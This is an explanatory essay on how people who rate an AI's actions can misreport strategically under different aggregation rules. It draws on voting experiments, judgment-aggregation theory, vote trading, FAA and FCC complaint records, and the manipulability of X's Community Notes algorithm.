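| Average | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Average without the highest and lowest grades | 4.67 | 3.33 |
| Median | 3 | 3 |

Exaggeration therefore moves the trimmed average further than the ordinary one here. The prediction assumes that people can coordinate. After the three residents with low grades have all reported 0, the trimmed average is 3.0. The two residents with an honest grade of 9 can raise it to 3.33 only if both report 10, because the rule would discard a single 10. Evaluators who never communicate might not manage this.

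Trimming has not kept financial institutions honest either. LIBOR, once a leading benchmark for interest rates, was a trimmed average of the rates at which major banks said they could borrow, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the reports. Rausser and colleagues note that banks submitting these reports faced criminal and civil charges of manipulation and paid huge settlements.

### What people do in experiments

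Louis and colleagues tested all three rules on 135 students in Cyprus. In each round, groups of five chose a number from 1 to 100. Each participant had an assigned number and earned more the closer the group's result was to it. They could see each other's assigned numbers and watch the votes change before time ran out. Each participant used only one rule, for up to 80 rounds.

| Rule | Average gap between vote and assigned number | Average gap between result and honest median | Average gap between result and honest average |
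|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 20.3 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| Trimmed average | 19.5 | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| Median | 12.5 | 2.3 | 11.2 |

Trimming hardly reduced misreporting overall, and the difference between 20.3 and 19.5 was not statistically significant. Participants at the extremes, however, misreported significantly less with trimming than under the ordinary average. The median reduced misreporting much more, but the last column shows that it was further from the group's honest average than the average of the exaggerated votes was. The researchers chose assigned numbers for which the rules should give different results, so the gaps between rules would probably be smaller in everyday use.

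Even under the median, many people do not report honestly. *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar experiment with groups of 21 and a scale from 0 to 20. When the average decided the result and participants knew how positions were distributed, 44.4% of votes were at the end of the scale that theory predicts, and 8.9% were honest. Under the median, 19.6% were honest, and this share did not grow with experience.

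The proof explains why the median might not reduce exaggeration. Under the median, a resident with an honest grade of 9 gets the same result from any report between 3 and 10, so reporting 9 has no advantage or disadvantage over the other grades in that range. People are more careful when their report matters. In the Cyprus experiment, participants who held the middle position under the median rule voted 2.8 away from their assigned number on average, while those at the extremes were off by 18.6. A building can therefore trust the median grade more than the individual grades, since some residents who wrote 0 may not have suffered badly.

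Exaggerating under the average seems to take some learning. In the experiment by De Sinopoli and colleagues, only about a quarter of votes were at the predicted extreme before participants began to see results. Participants who had studied game theory were more likely to vote this way, so averaging gives an advantage to evaluators who understand it.

Puppe and Rollmann (2021) studied a harder task in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment*. Their 120 participants, in groups of five, divided 100 units of money among three projects. One rule averaged each group's proposals, and the other took the median for each project and then scaled the three medians to total 100.

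Because of the scaling, this median rule is not strategyproof. In one of the experiment's cases, a participant wanted to divide the money 20, 20 and 60. If everyone was honest, the medians were 10, 10 and 60, which the rule scaled up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. By proposing 35, 35 and 30, the participant could change the medians to 10, 10 and 30, which scale up to exactly 20, 20 and 60. Nobody in the experiment found this trick or the similar one in another case.

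About 19% of proposals were honest under the median rule and 6% under the average. Participants also earned more under the median, 39.3 points per round compared with 33.3. Puppe and Rollmann chose preferences for which both rules should produce the same results if everyone played the most obvious equilibrium, so the difference came from how people actually behaved. They caution that other preferences could lead to a different ranking of the two rules.

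### The case for averaging

The median can be extreme when opinion is divided. Suppose 51 out of 100 residents give the heating 0 and 49 give it 10. The median is 0, the same as if the 49 had not graded at all. The average is 4.9, and nobody can exaggerate because every grade is already at one end of the scale.

Renault and Trannoy generalize this argument. In a large group whose honest average is 5, exaggeration can move the average no lower than about 2.9 and no higher than about 7.1, while the median could be anywhere from 0 to 10. The exaggerated average has the narrower range whenever the honest average is between 2.5 and 7.5. These ranges describe worst cases, and the median can still be closer to the honest average for a particular group. In one of their examples, adapted to a ten-point scale, the honest average is 2.8, the median is 3.3 and the exaggerated average is 4.

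Another defense, from Rosar (2015), *Continuous decisions by a committee*, is to change the grades that people may report. Rosar proves that when each person's private information is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, the average serves the group better than the median if the organizer chooses the allowed reports well. In large groups, this also holds for many other distributions.

Suppose nine residents' honest grades are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, and each resident knows only their own. When the collective grade is the average, nearly everyone whose honest grade is below 5 reports the minimum, and nearly everyone above 5 reports the maximum. Honest grades below 5 average 2.5, and those above 5 average 7.5. So if the form allows only grades from 2.5 to 7.5, the exaggerated reports are about right on average. The table gives the typical distance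 (the root mean square) between the collective grade and the honest average.

| Rule | Typical distance from the honest average |
|---|---|
| Average, grades from 0 to 10 allowed | 0.86 |
| Median | 0.82 |
| Average, only grades from 2.5 to 7.5 allowed | 0.46 |
| Median with eight evenly spaced fixed grades added | 0.47 |

Narrowing the scale cuts the average's error almost in half, making it much more accurate than the ordinary median. But a median with fixed grades added is almost as accurate, and evaluators still do best by grading honestly.

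A narrow scale also works badly when the organizer misjudges what people are likely to think. If the heating fails completely and all nine residents would honestly give it 0, the collective grade still can't go below 2.5. The median would be 0 with or without the fixed grades.

Rausser and colleagues disagree that restricting reports helps. In their model, once the scale covers every honest value, making it wider changes nothing, and making it narrower than that does harm. Their evaluators have fixed leanings that everyone knows about, whereas Rosar's are alike until they receive their private information, so nobody expects a particular neighbor to pull the grade down. A narrower scale is therefore more promising for residents whose opinions vary from night to night than for a building permanently divided between people who want warmth and people who want low bills.

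### How badly were the worst-affected residents hurt?

The median does not depend on how far below it the lowest grades are. Suppose two of five residents give a cold night 0 because it made them ill, and the other three give it 6. The median is 6, and it would still be 6 if the two had been only slightly uncomfortable and had given it 5.

Renault and Trannoy consider it an advantage of the average that, unlike the median, it reflects the size of differences in opinion. With honest grades, the average would be 3.6 if the two residents were ill and 5.6 if they were uncomfortable. But in both cases, those two have a reason to report 0 to lower the average, and the other three would respond by reporting 10. The average would then be 6.0 whether the two were ill or uncomfortable. So the average shows how badly people were hurt only to the extent that they resist exaggerating.

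The building can do better by using the second-lowest grade, which is 0 if the two residents were ill and 5 if they were uncomfortable. This rule is strategyproof because it is one of the medians with fixed grades, and the result is low only if at least two people give low grades. But if one resident is ill and the other four are fine, the second-lowest grade does not reflect the illness. The lowest grade would, but using it would also let the rival firm's employee bring the result down to 0 alone.

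## What changes when evaluators judge several connected actions?

Quota rules and the median reward honesty when evaluators judge one action on its own, but one answer often affects another. A verdict may depend on several findings, for example when an action counts as bad only if it caused harm and the AI could have foreseen that harm. Evaluators who judge many actions may also trade support, each objecting to an action they don't mind so that others will object to one they do mind. In both situations, a majority vote can give evaluators a reason to lie.

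### Verdicts built from findings

Suppose the building's AI turns down the heating during a storm, and a resident falls ill. Three evaluators must decide whether the cold caused harm and whether harm was foreseeable. The action is bad only if both answers are yes.

| Evaluator | Did the cold cause harm? | Was harm foreseeable? | Honest verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | bad |
| B | yes | no | acceptable |
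| C | no | yes | acceptable |
| Majority | yes | yes | acceptable |

Most of the three evaluators accept each finding, so a vote on the findings makes the action "bad". Yet two of them think the action was acceptable, so a direct vote on the verdict clears the AI. This puzzle comes from legal theory. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012) retells the classic version, in which three judges must decide whether a contract existed and whether the defendant broke it.

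If the vote is on the findings, B has a reason to lie. Once B denies that the cold caused harm, only A still reports it, and the verdict changes to "acceptable". C can get the same result by denying that harm was foreseeable. Dietrich and List point out that people in B's and C's position who care only about the verdict can never lose by denying both findings.

B thinks the action was acceptable and lies only about a reason, to get the verdict B considers right.

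### Why almost every rule leaves a temptation

Voting on findings lets B manipulate the verdict because the verdict depends on what people report about harm and foreseeability. Taking separate majority votes on harm, foreseeability and the verdict avoids this, but can produce contradictory answers, as in the last row of the table.

Dietrich and List prove that this conflict is hard to avoid. Their theorem concerns rules that let evaluators report any consistent set of answers, always produce a complete and consistent set of collective answers, and can produce either answer to each question. If the questions are closely connected, the only such rule that nobody can manipulate is one that always copies the same evaluator's answers. "Closely connected" means that a chain of conditional implications leads from any answer to any other. One such implication is that "the cold caused harm" implies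 "the action was bad" for someone who accepts the definition of "bad" and thinks harm was foreseeable.

The theorem applies to groups that also vote on the definition of "bad". If the building fixes the definition in advance, the only rule that works and treats everyone equally is to require unanimity for each finding and for a "bad" verdict. Under any lower quota, the group can establish both findings without enough votes for "bad". With nine residents and a quota of five, for example, five could accept harm and five could accept foreseeability while only one accepted both.

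If "bad" instead means that the AI caused harm *or* broke a house rule, the only suitable quota is one, so that a single report is enough to establish either finding and condemn the action. But a quota of one works badly when the definition requires two findings, such as harm and foreseeability. If B reports only harm, C reports only foreseeability, and A approves the action, it is condemned even though none of them thinks it was bad.

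The nine residents can also avoid collective contradictions by requiring seven votes for any answer, yes or no, and otherwise leaving the question unanswered. For the group to accept harm, foreseeability and "acceptable" together, at most two residents could dissent on each. At least three would then have to hold all three views, which no consistent person can do. The drawback is that a six-to-three split leaves the question unanswered.

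Majority voting on every question also works if the evaluators differ only in strictness. A strict evaluator might accept both findings, a moderate one only the finding of harm, and a lenient one neither. The majority then always agrees with the middle evaluator, whose answers are consistent. B and C don't fit this pattern, because each accepts a finding that the other rejects.

### When people care only about the verdict

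Whether B lies depends on what B wants. Dietrich and List call people *outcome-oriented* if they care only about the final verdict and *reason-oriented* if they care only about the findings. Voting on findings is strategyproof for reason-oriented people, because a reason-oriented B who believes a harm occurred wants the group to find that it did. Voting directly on the verdict is strategyproof for both types.

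The two methods lead to the same verdict if everyone is outcome-oriented. Evaluators who think the action was bad do best by reporting every finding, and those who think it was acceptable do best by denying them all. Each finding therefore gets as many votes as a "bad" verdict would get in a direct vote. In the storm case, A reports both findings while B and C deny both, so each finding fails by two votes to one.

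The verdicts match, but voting on findings leaves a false record. The group has officially denied that the cold caused harm, although two of its three members believe it did. An engineer who used the record to decide whether to change the heating would get the wrong answer.

Complicated definitions might make it harder to find a useful lie. Endriss and colleagues study evaluators who want as many of the group's answers as possible to match their own. They prove that deciding whether such an evaluator can gain by lying in a vote on findings is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every large case. They also warn against relying on this kind of result for protection in practice. In the storm case, the useful lie is easy to find because B only has to say "no".

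### The case for voting on findings

Voting on findings lets a group give reasons for its verdicts and can make those verdicts more accurate. Suppose nine evaluators report honestly, and each has a 70% chance of being right about each finding, independently of the others. The table shows how often each method condemns the action.

| What is true | Vote on findings | Vote on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
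| Foreseeable harm (bad) | 81% | 48% |
| Harm nobody could foresee (acceptable) | 9% | 2% |
| No harm, none foreseeable (acceptable) | 1% | 0.1% |

The direct vote misses more than half of the bad actions because an evaluator must be right about both findings to recognize one. Each evaluator has only a 49% chance of that, so there is usually no majority to condemn a bad action. Voting on findings condemns a few more acceptable actions but catches many more bad ones. If the evaluators are outcome-oriented and insist on their own verdicts, however, the share of bad actions caught falls from 81% to 48%.

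Evaluators who share a goal may be able to correct for the weakness of the direct vote. De Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, study rational people who all want the correct decision. Voting on findings uses their information better in a group of any size, but the advantage is usually tiny in a large group. So a small panel that agrees on its aims has the most to gain from voting on findings, while a large or divided group risks false findings for little or no benefit.

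### How three evaluators can trade false objections

People can also gain by lying about actions that have no logical connection. Suppose five evaluators judge three actions by majority rule.

| Evaluator | Action *a* | Action *b* | Action *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bad | bad | acceptable |
| 2 | acceptable | bad | bad |
| 3 | bad | acceptable | bad |
| 4 | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
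| 5 | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |

When all five evaluators vote honestly, each action gets two objections, so the majority clears all three. Evaluators 1, 2 and 3 each agree with only one of the three verdicts.

Evaluators 1, 2 and 3 can do better by agreeing to add one false objection each. Evaluator 1 objects to *c*, evaluator 2 to *a* and evaluator 3 to *b*. Every action now has three objections, so the majority condemns all three, and each of these three evaluators agrees with two verdicts instead of one. But evaluators 4 and 5, who agreed with all three verdicts before, now agree with none. Across all five evaluators, the number of agreements falls from nine to six.

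This example comes from Botan and colleagues, who assume that people want to agree with as many verdicts as possible and weigh them equally. The researchers prove that two people can't both gain from such a deal under the monotonic rules that already protect against a single liar. If the two agree about an action, voting honestly already gives the verdict they want its best chance. If they disagree, changing the verdict helps one exactly as much as it hurts the other. Either way, the deal can't raise their combined number of agreements.

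With three traders, a changed verdict can please two of them and displease only one, and a deal can spread the losses so that all three gain overall. Botan and colleagues prove that almost every reasonable rule is vulnerable to manipulation by groups of three or more when the actions are logically independent. Majority rule with exactly three evaluators is an exception because the traders would be all the evaluators, so overturning a majority would displease at least two of them and please at most one.

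With more than three evaluators, every quota rule allows some profitable deal, but the kind of lie depends on the quota. Evaluators can trade false objections only if the quota is at least three, because two traders must already object to an action before the third adds a false objection. They can trade feigned approvals if there are at least two more evaluators than the quota. In a building with nine residents, majority rule permits both kinds of deal, while a veto permits only feigned approvals.

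Suppose that under a veto rule, evaluator 1 is the only one who objects to *a*, evaluator 2 the only one who objects to *b*, and evaluator 3 the only one who objects to *c*. If they vote honestly, all three actions count as bad. If they all drop their objections, all three actions pass, and each of these evaluators agrees with two verdicts instead of one. Evaluators 4 and 5, who approve of everything, agree with all three verdicts instead of none. The deal benefits everyone if all the verdicts matter equally, but it removes the objections that a veto is meant to protect. Evaluator 1 would be worse off if *a* made them seriously ill and the other two verdicts were minor.

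### Why these deals are fragile

A trader can do even better by breaking the deal. Under majority rule, once the other two evaluators have cast their false objections, evaluator 1 can vote honestly on *c*. The majority then condemns *a* and *b* but clears *c*, which is exactly what evaluator 1 wanted.

The table shows how many of the three verdicts a trader agrees with.

| Other traders who keep the deal | Trader keeps the deal | Trader breaks it |
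|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

A trader who breaks the deal always gains one verdict, whatever the others do. A trader who keeps it while both partners break it agrees with none of the verdicts, which is worse than if nobody had made a deal. Botan and colleagues prove that such deals always have this weakness under monotonic rules that judge each action separately. If a trader's lie is needed to change a verdict, it changes that verdict in the direction the trader doesn't want, so the trader gains by taking the lie back. Group members who expect each other to do this have no reason to make the deal.

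This protection is weaker when the same people judge actions every month, because someone who breaks a deal in January may find no partners in February. It is also weaker when votes are public. *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (2016), a study of legislators, notes that a roll call shows each trader whether a partner kept their word.

Hiding individual votes doesn't always conceal a broken promise. If the majority clears *c* after all, evaluators 2 and 3 can work out that evaluator 1 was responsible, because both of them wanted *c* condemned and had no reason to approve it.

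Olympic judging shows how hard it is to stop such trades. Zitzewitz (2006) found that figure skating judges appeared to trade votes and judge in blocs, while ski jumping judges compensated for the national biases of others on their panel. *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2012) examines a later reform in figure skating. After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union tried to disrupt collusion by hiding which judge had given which mark, though this also makes it harder for outsiders to spot a biased judge. According to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*, favoritism and vote trading together rose by about 20% under the new system. The rise was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that secrecy made things worse, but there was no sign of improvement.

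### Trades between people with unequal stakes

Two evaluators can both benefit from trading false objections if each cares more about a different action. Suppose evaluator 1 loses 8 from action *a* and gains 2 from action *b*, while evaluator 2 gains 2 from *a* and loses 8 from *b*. If each action is one objection short of a majority, each evaluator can falsely object to the action that hurts the other. Each then gives up a gain of 2 and avoids a loss of 8.

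Such trades may let people use their influence where they have the most at stake, which majority rule alone does not, but they also affect everyone outside the deal. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, describe an example by Riker and Brams in which a series of trades leaves everybody worse off. In a version adapted to AI, three evaluators judge six actions by an AI. Each evaluator gains 2 or 3 from each of four actions and loses 4 from each of the other two. Every action benefits two evaluators and hurts the third, so honest majority voting clears all six. If the majority condemns an action, the AI undoes it and nobody gains or loses from it.

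| Stage | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After 2 and 3 trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After 1 and 2 also trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After 1 and 3 also trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each trade, two evaluators each falsely object to the action that hurts the other most. Both gain, but the third evaluator loses more than the two gain together. After three trades, a majority has condemned each of the six actions, and every evaluator has 0 instead of 2. The example assumes that evaluators keep their promises and don't think ahead to later trades.

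Casella and Macé conclude from their survey that vote trading reliably benefits a group only under restrictive assumptions. Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, likewise finds that when committee members don't know each other's preferences, trades usually reduce the group's total benefit by overriding majorities, although they are very valuable for some patterns of preferences. In such committees, a trade can also easily achieve nothing, because the partner may already have planned to vote the desired way or the extra vote may not change the outcome.

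Trading also gives people a reason to lie before the vote. Jones notes that voters who had to state their preferences would misstate them to seem like better trading partners. For example, a resident who already plans to object to an action could pretend to like it, then agree to object in return for a favor.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2021) let participants exchange votes. Participants did trade, and the results moved toward allocations from which no pair could gain by trading again. The experiment gave less support to the model's predictions about which trades people would make along the way.

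### Sharing verdicts more evenly

Deals might be less attractive in a building where nobody disagrees with too many verdicts. One way to achieve this is to choose the verdicts that minimize the number of disagreements for whoever disagrees most. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) proves that no strategyproof rule can always do this, or always keep everyone's number of disagreements as equal as possible.

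Suppose nine residents judge six nights and agree that colder nights are worse. Eight residents think every night was acceptable, while the ninth thinks the two coldest were bad. The rule that minimizes the largest number of verdicts any resident disagrees with labels only the coldest night bad, so nobody disagrees with more than one verdict. If the ninth resident claims that the four coldest nights were bad, the rule labels the two coldest bad, which is the result that resident wanted. A separate majority vote on each night would remove this reason to exaggerate, but it would label all six nights acceptable, and the ninth resident would disagree with two verdicts.

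### Verdicts as precedents

Precedent connects actions over time because the verdict on one action helps decide later verdicts. Suppose the AI lowers the building's temperature to 16 degrees during a fuel shortage. All nine residents think this was acceptable in an emergency, but five would think it bad on an ordinary night. If they judge each night separately, everyone can be honest. The group accepts the action in the emergency by nine votes to none and judges it bad on an ordinary night by five to four.

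Now suppose the first verdict is binding whenever the AI does the same thing again. An honest vote on the emergency would let the AI keep the building at 16 degrees on ordinary nights too, against the wishes of five residents. To prevent this, those five have to object to an emergency action they think was right. This is the same problem as voting on findings, because the verdict on an ordinary night now depends on what people reported about a different question.

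It also resembles a vote trade, because the five residents give up the verdict they want on one night to get the verdicts they want on later nights. Unlike vote traders, they don't depend on a partner who might break a promise. The temptation grows with the number of nights the precedent will govern. A resident who cares equally about every verdict would accept one wrong verdict to prevent twenty.

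A precedent can also encourage honesty if it applies to findings. Dietrich and List mention precedent as a reason why people might care about a group's findings as well as its verdict. In the storm case, B could clear the AI by denying that the cold caused harm, but the group would then have officially found such cold harmless. If later panels had to accept that finding, B might prefer to report the harm and put up with one unfair "bad" verdict.

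Other people may want a false finding *because* it will bind later panels. Suppose everyone agrees that the AI could not have foreseen any harm on one night, so it is certain to be cleared. The landlord's friends on the panel can still deny that the cold caused any harm, hoping the finding will protect the AI on a later night when the danger is obvious.

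## How many coordinated complaints does it take to change a verdict?

The landlord's friends can put a false finding on record because they have seats on a fixed panel, where each member reports once. Many complaint systems are instead open channels, where anyone can report repeatedly and one person may use several accounts. A campaign in an open channel can add reports without persuading anyone who has already judged the action.

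### Campaign size under each rule

Suppose the heating AI runs a whole district, and 1,000 people report on one cold night, 600 approving and 400 objecting. Everyone is honest, and both sides report an average stake of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. A campaign then adds its own reports, and under the stakes-weighted rule each campaigner claims a stake of 10. The last column reverses the honest reports, so 600 people object and 400 approve.

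| Rule | False objections needed to condemn the action | Feigned approvals needed to clear it after 600 honest objections |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | 1, even if everyone else approves | no number is enough |
| Majority | 201 | 200 |
| Stakes-weighted | 41 | 40 |

Under a veto, the 400 honest objections have already condemned the action, so a campaign can change the verdict only when everyone else approves. Under majority rule, the campaign must close a gap of 200 and add one more objection. Under the stakes-weighted rule, the approvers lead 1,200 to 800, so 40 claims of 10 produce a tie and a 41st changes the verdict.

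In general, with *A* approvals, *O* objections, an average honest stake of *s* and a maximum of *m*, the number of campaigners must exceed

(*A* − *O*) × *s*/*m*.

The campaign can be small here because each campaigner outweighs five honest reporters. If honest stakes averaged 5, changing the verdict would take 101 campaigners. If everyone had already learned to claim 10, it would take 201, the same as under majority rule.

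The formula depends on the margin, not on how many people report. If 505 people approve and 495 object, 11 false objections are enough to change the verdict under majority rule, and three are enough under the stakes-weighted rule. A large turnout therefore gives little protection when opinion is closely divided.

On a fixed panel of 1,000, a campaign has to recruit existing members. Under majority rule, 101 of the 600 approvers would have to switch. Under the stakes-weighted rule, 34 would be enough if each claimed a stake of 10 after switching. The objectors could also win without recruiting anybody if 51 of them raised their claims from 2 to 10. Overturning a fixed panel's verdict thus takes fewer people, but the campaign has to reach particular people, any of whom may refuse or expose it.

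Some open channels accept only complaints. If the district suspends the AI after 500 complaints, and 400 people have complained honestly, a campaign needs 100 more, whether 600 or 600,000 other people are satisfied.

### A few people file many of the complaints

In an open channel, 201 reports could come from fewer than 201 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration takes complaints about aircraft noise through an online portal. In the first three months of 2026, one person in Jacksonville, Florida, filed 441 complaints, or about five a day. If the district counted reports instead of people, someone who filed that many could overturn the majority alone.

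The table draws on the FAA's *Responding to the Nation's Aviation Noise Concerns, 2024* and its reports for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. "Repeat filers" are people with more than seven repeat complaints.

| Period | Complaints | People | Share from the five busiest postal areas | Share from repeat filers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23,251 | 5,686 | 37% (21 people) | 66% (117 people) |
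| October–December 2025 | 2,547 | 956 | 31% (9 people) | 54% (85 people) |
| January–March 2026 | 5,235 | 1,856 | 26% (12 people) | 48% (71 people) |

In 2024, the 117 repeat filers averaged 132 complaints each, while everyone else averaged 1.4. Someone who complains once a month counts as a repeat filer over a year but not over a quarter, so the lower shares in the two later periods don't show that complaints are becoming less concentrated.

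Counting complaints and counting people can give opposite impressions of where the problem is. These are the five airports with the most complaints in the first quarter of 2026:

| Airport | Complaints | People |
|---|---|---|
| Jacksonville, Florida | 439 | 1 |
| Santa Rosa, California | 363 | 17 |
| Waterford, Michigan | 235 | 3 |
| New Haven, Connecticut | 126 | 2 |
| Stuart, Florida | 109 | 68 |

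Jacksonville ranks first and Stuart last by number of complaints, but the two switch places when ranked by number of people. The FAA doesn't treat complaints as votes. In that quarter it answered 1,464 and left 3,002 unanswered because they were repeats or didn't qualify for a response.

Complaints made directly to airports can be even more concentrated. In *Airport Noise NIMBYism*, Dourado and Russell (2016) collected the records of several large US airports. Two people in one house in Washington, DC, filed 6,852 of the 8,760 complaints (78%) that Reagan National Airport received in 2015, or almost 19 a day. One person living 30 miles from Denver's airport filed 73% of its complaints, and one person 13 miles from Washington Dulles filed 84%.

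San Francisco's airport recorded 890,376 complaints that year from 9,561 callers, an average of 93 each. One or two people could not have made that many, but 53 residents of one town made 25,259 complaints in October alone.

Dourado and Russell, writing for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, worry that a small minority has pushed regulators toward noise limits that are too strict. Their evidence for this influence is weaker than their evidence that complaints are concentrated among a few people. They note that US noise standards have become steadily stricter and call this circumstantial evidence that complaints work. But standards could also have become stricter because aircraft noise bothers many people who never complain.

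In *Researchers*, MPR News criticized the report's tone and looked up the figures for Minneapolis, which the report had left out. In one month, 308 people filed 6,196 complaints about the main airport there. That is still about 20 per person, but complaints from 308 people are harder to dismiss than complaints from one household.

### Why a frequent complainer may be telling the truth

These records show who filed complaints but not what the complainers believed. A person who files 19 complaints a day may be accurately reporting 19 loud flights. Distance from the airport doesn't show whether the complaints are accurate either. Dourado and Russell themselves note that new flight procedures send more aircraft along the same approach paths, which brings more noise to the people below.

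Such a person may be like the resident with a stake of 8 in the heating case, and the thousands who stay silent may have stakes near zero. Filing 441 complaints takes time, so it is better evidence that the person cares than writing 10 on a form that asks for a number from 0 to 10. It is still poor evidence of *how much* they care compared with others, because a retired person has more free time than a nurse with two jobs, and software that files complaints automatically would remove the effort.

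Repeated complaints mislead mainly when someone reads the total as a number of people. An honest neighbor who objects to 40 separate nights of heating has given 40 honest verdicts, and the district miscounts if it treats them as 40 votes against a single night. That mistake is easier to avoid when a record gives both the number of complaints and the number of people who made them, as the FAA's does.

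### When an organization supplies the complaints

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, had the opposite problem because it received huge numbers of complaints, mostly through one organization. According to a Mediaweek report reproduced in Outside the Beltway's *Activists Dominate Content Complaints*, the FCC received fewer than 350 complaints about indecent broadcasts in each of 2000 and 2001, about 14,000 in 2002 and more than 240,000 in 2003. Its chairman, Michael Powell, told the Senate that the figures showed a dramatic rise in public concern.

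The FCC later estimated that the Parents Television Council, an activist group, had filed 99.8% of the 2003 complaints. That leaves roughly 480 from everyone else, not many more than the total before the surge.

The FCC's counting method made the surge look bigger. The policy analyst Adam Thierer found that the agency measured indecency complaints differently from all other kinds (*Questions about FCC indecency numbers*, Technology Liberation Front, 2005). According to Reason's *Does Brent Bozell Run the FCC?*, when a group sent many identical computer-generated messages, the FCC counted each one separately. It also separately counted copies of the same message sent to different FCC offices.

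In 2004, the FCC proposed fining 169 stations for an episode of Fox's reality show *Married by America* that had reached 5.1 million households. It reported receiving 159 complaints, and Fox asked to see them. Fox Broadcasting Company's *Opposition to Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2004) says the FCC then confirmed only 90, from 23 people. All but four of the complaints were identical, and only one person claimed to have watched the show. Fox was contesting the fine, but the corrected count came from the FCC.

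A similar pattern lay behind a $3.6 million fine over an episode of the CBS drama *Without a Trace*. Technology Liberation Front's *WSJ article on FCC indecency complaints* (2006) reports that the Wall Street Journal obtained the complaints and found that all but three appeared to be form letters. About 2% of complainants had added their own comments.

None of this proves that the complainers lied. Someone can sincerely object to a program after reading a description of it, and signing a form letter is a normal way to support a cause. *Live or Die by FCC Indecency Complaints?* (2010) argues that complaint drives give politicians credible information about a group's political strength. A group that can get 100,000 people to write in can probably also get many of them to vote. But the complaints reveal little about what the rest of the audience thought of the program.

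The distinction matters because the FCC's definition of indecency refers to public opinion. Material must be patently offensive by "contemporary community standards for the broadcast medium". Fox objected that in another case the FCC had cited more than 500,000 complaints, apparently as evidence of those standards. If complaints help define the standards, an organized group can both report violations and change what counts as one.

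Even so, the FCC says its staff review each complaint and open an investigation if it suggests a violation, so one good complaint can achieve more than thousands of weak ones. In 2003, the agency's enforcement bureau denied complaints about a live broadcast of the Golden Globe Awards. The Parents Television Council got the FCC to reverse that decision by appealing, which is hard for a lone viewer to do.

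Complaints from individual viewers often fared badly. *In the Dark* (Belmas, Love and Foy, 2007) analyzes 261 complaints that the FCC denied in 2004, most of them from individuals. The FCC denied 36 of these because they didn't give enough context. One father who complained about swearing in cartoons waited 204 days before the agency told him to send a recording or transcript, which he was unlikely to still have.

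The FCC eventually cut the *Married by America* fine from $1.18 million to $91,000. Under a new policy, described in Next TV's *FCC Fines 13 Fox Stations for 2003 Episode of Married by America*, it fined only the 13 stations in places where someone had complained, at $7,000 each. The policy made the total number of complaints less important but gave campaigners a reason to spread them over many places.

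Fox later accused campaigners of faking such a spread. According to Next TV's *Fox to FCC*, the company said that near-identical complaints about a *Family Guy* episode, supposedly from viewers across the country, all had Miami postmarks.

### Requiring agreement across camps

Another way to weaken a campaign is to require support from people who usually disagree with each other. In Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, users propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). X displays a note only if it appeals to people with different viewpoints. Meta and TikTok have adopted similar systems.

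The scoring algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* will give to note *n* as

μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

The first term, μ, is users' general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is how lenient this user is, and *i*ₙ is the note's own quality score. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which in practice usually resembles the political left-right spectrum. Their product is positive when the user and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways.

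The algorithm estimates all these numbers by finding the values that best reproduce the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy for the quality score as for the viewpoint scores. If only one camp likes a note, the algorithm therefore attributes much of that support to a shared viewpoint. If both camps like it, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, so the quality score rises. X normally displays a note if its quality score is above 0.40.

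The table applies the formula to four notes, each with 100 raters. It places the camps at +0.5 and −0.5 on the viewpoint scale, assumes no rater is especially lenient or strict, and sets μ to 0.17, the value the algorithm estimates from real data.

| Who rates the note | Rated helpful | Quality score | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 from one camp, all "helpful"; 20 from the other, all "not helpful" | 80% | 0.31 | no |
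| 50 from each camp, 70% of each "helpful" | 70% | 0.46 | yes |
| 100 from one camp, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.35 | no |
| 50 from each camp, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.72 | yes |

The third note fails with 100% support, even though the second succeeds with 70%. The third note's score would stay below 0.37 no matter how many more supporters it gained from the same camp. Both failing notes would also fail a second test, which rejects notes whose viewpoint score is too far from zero.

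If the district used a rule like this for the heating, it would condemn an action only when people who usually want warmth and people who usually want low bills both objected. A campaign by one side would achieve little, whether it had 201 members or 20,000. But the rule would also ignore an honest minority if everyone who suffered on the cold night belonged to the side that usually wants warmth. A cross-camp rule gives such a group almost none of the complete protection it would have under a veto.

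### How many raters can defeat a cross-camp rule?

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), Truong, Wu and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. Their main simulations had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. They set each note's true helpfulness themselves, so they could see which of the algorithm's decisions were wrong.

When about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they thought helpful, without coordinating with each other, the system published only unhelpful notes.

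X has a filter that discards raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the algorithm's decisions. It caught most of the bad raters when there were few of them. Once they made up around 12% of raters, they had changed so many decisions that their ratings matched the results, and the filter stopped discarding them.

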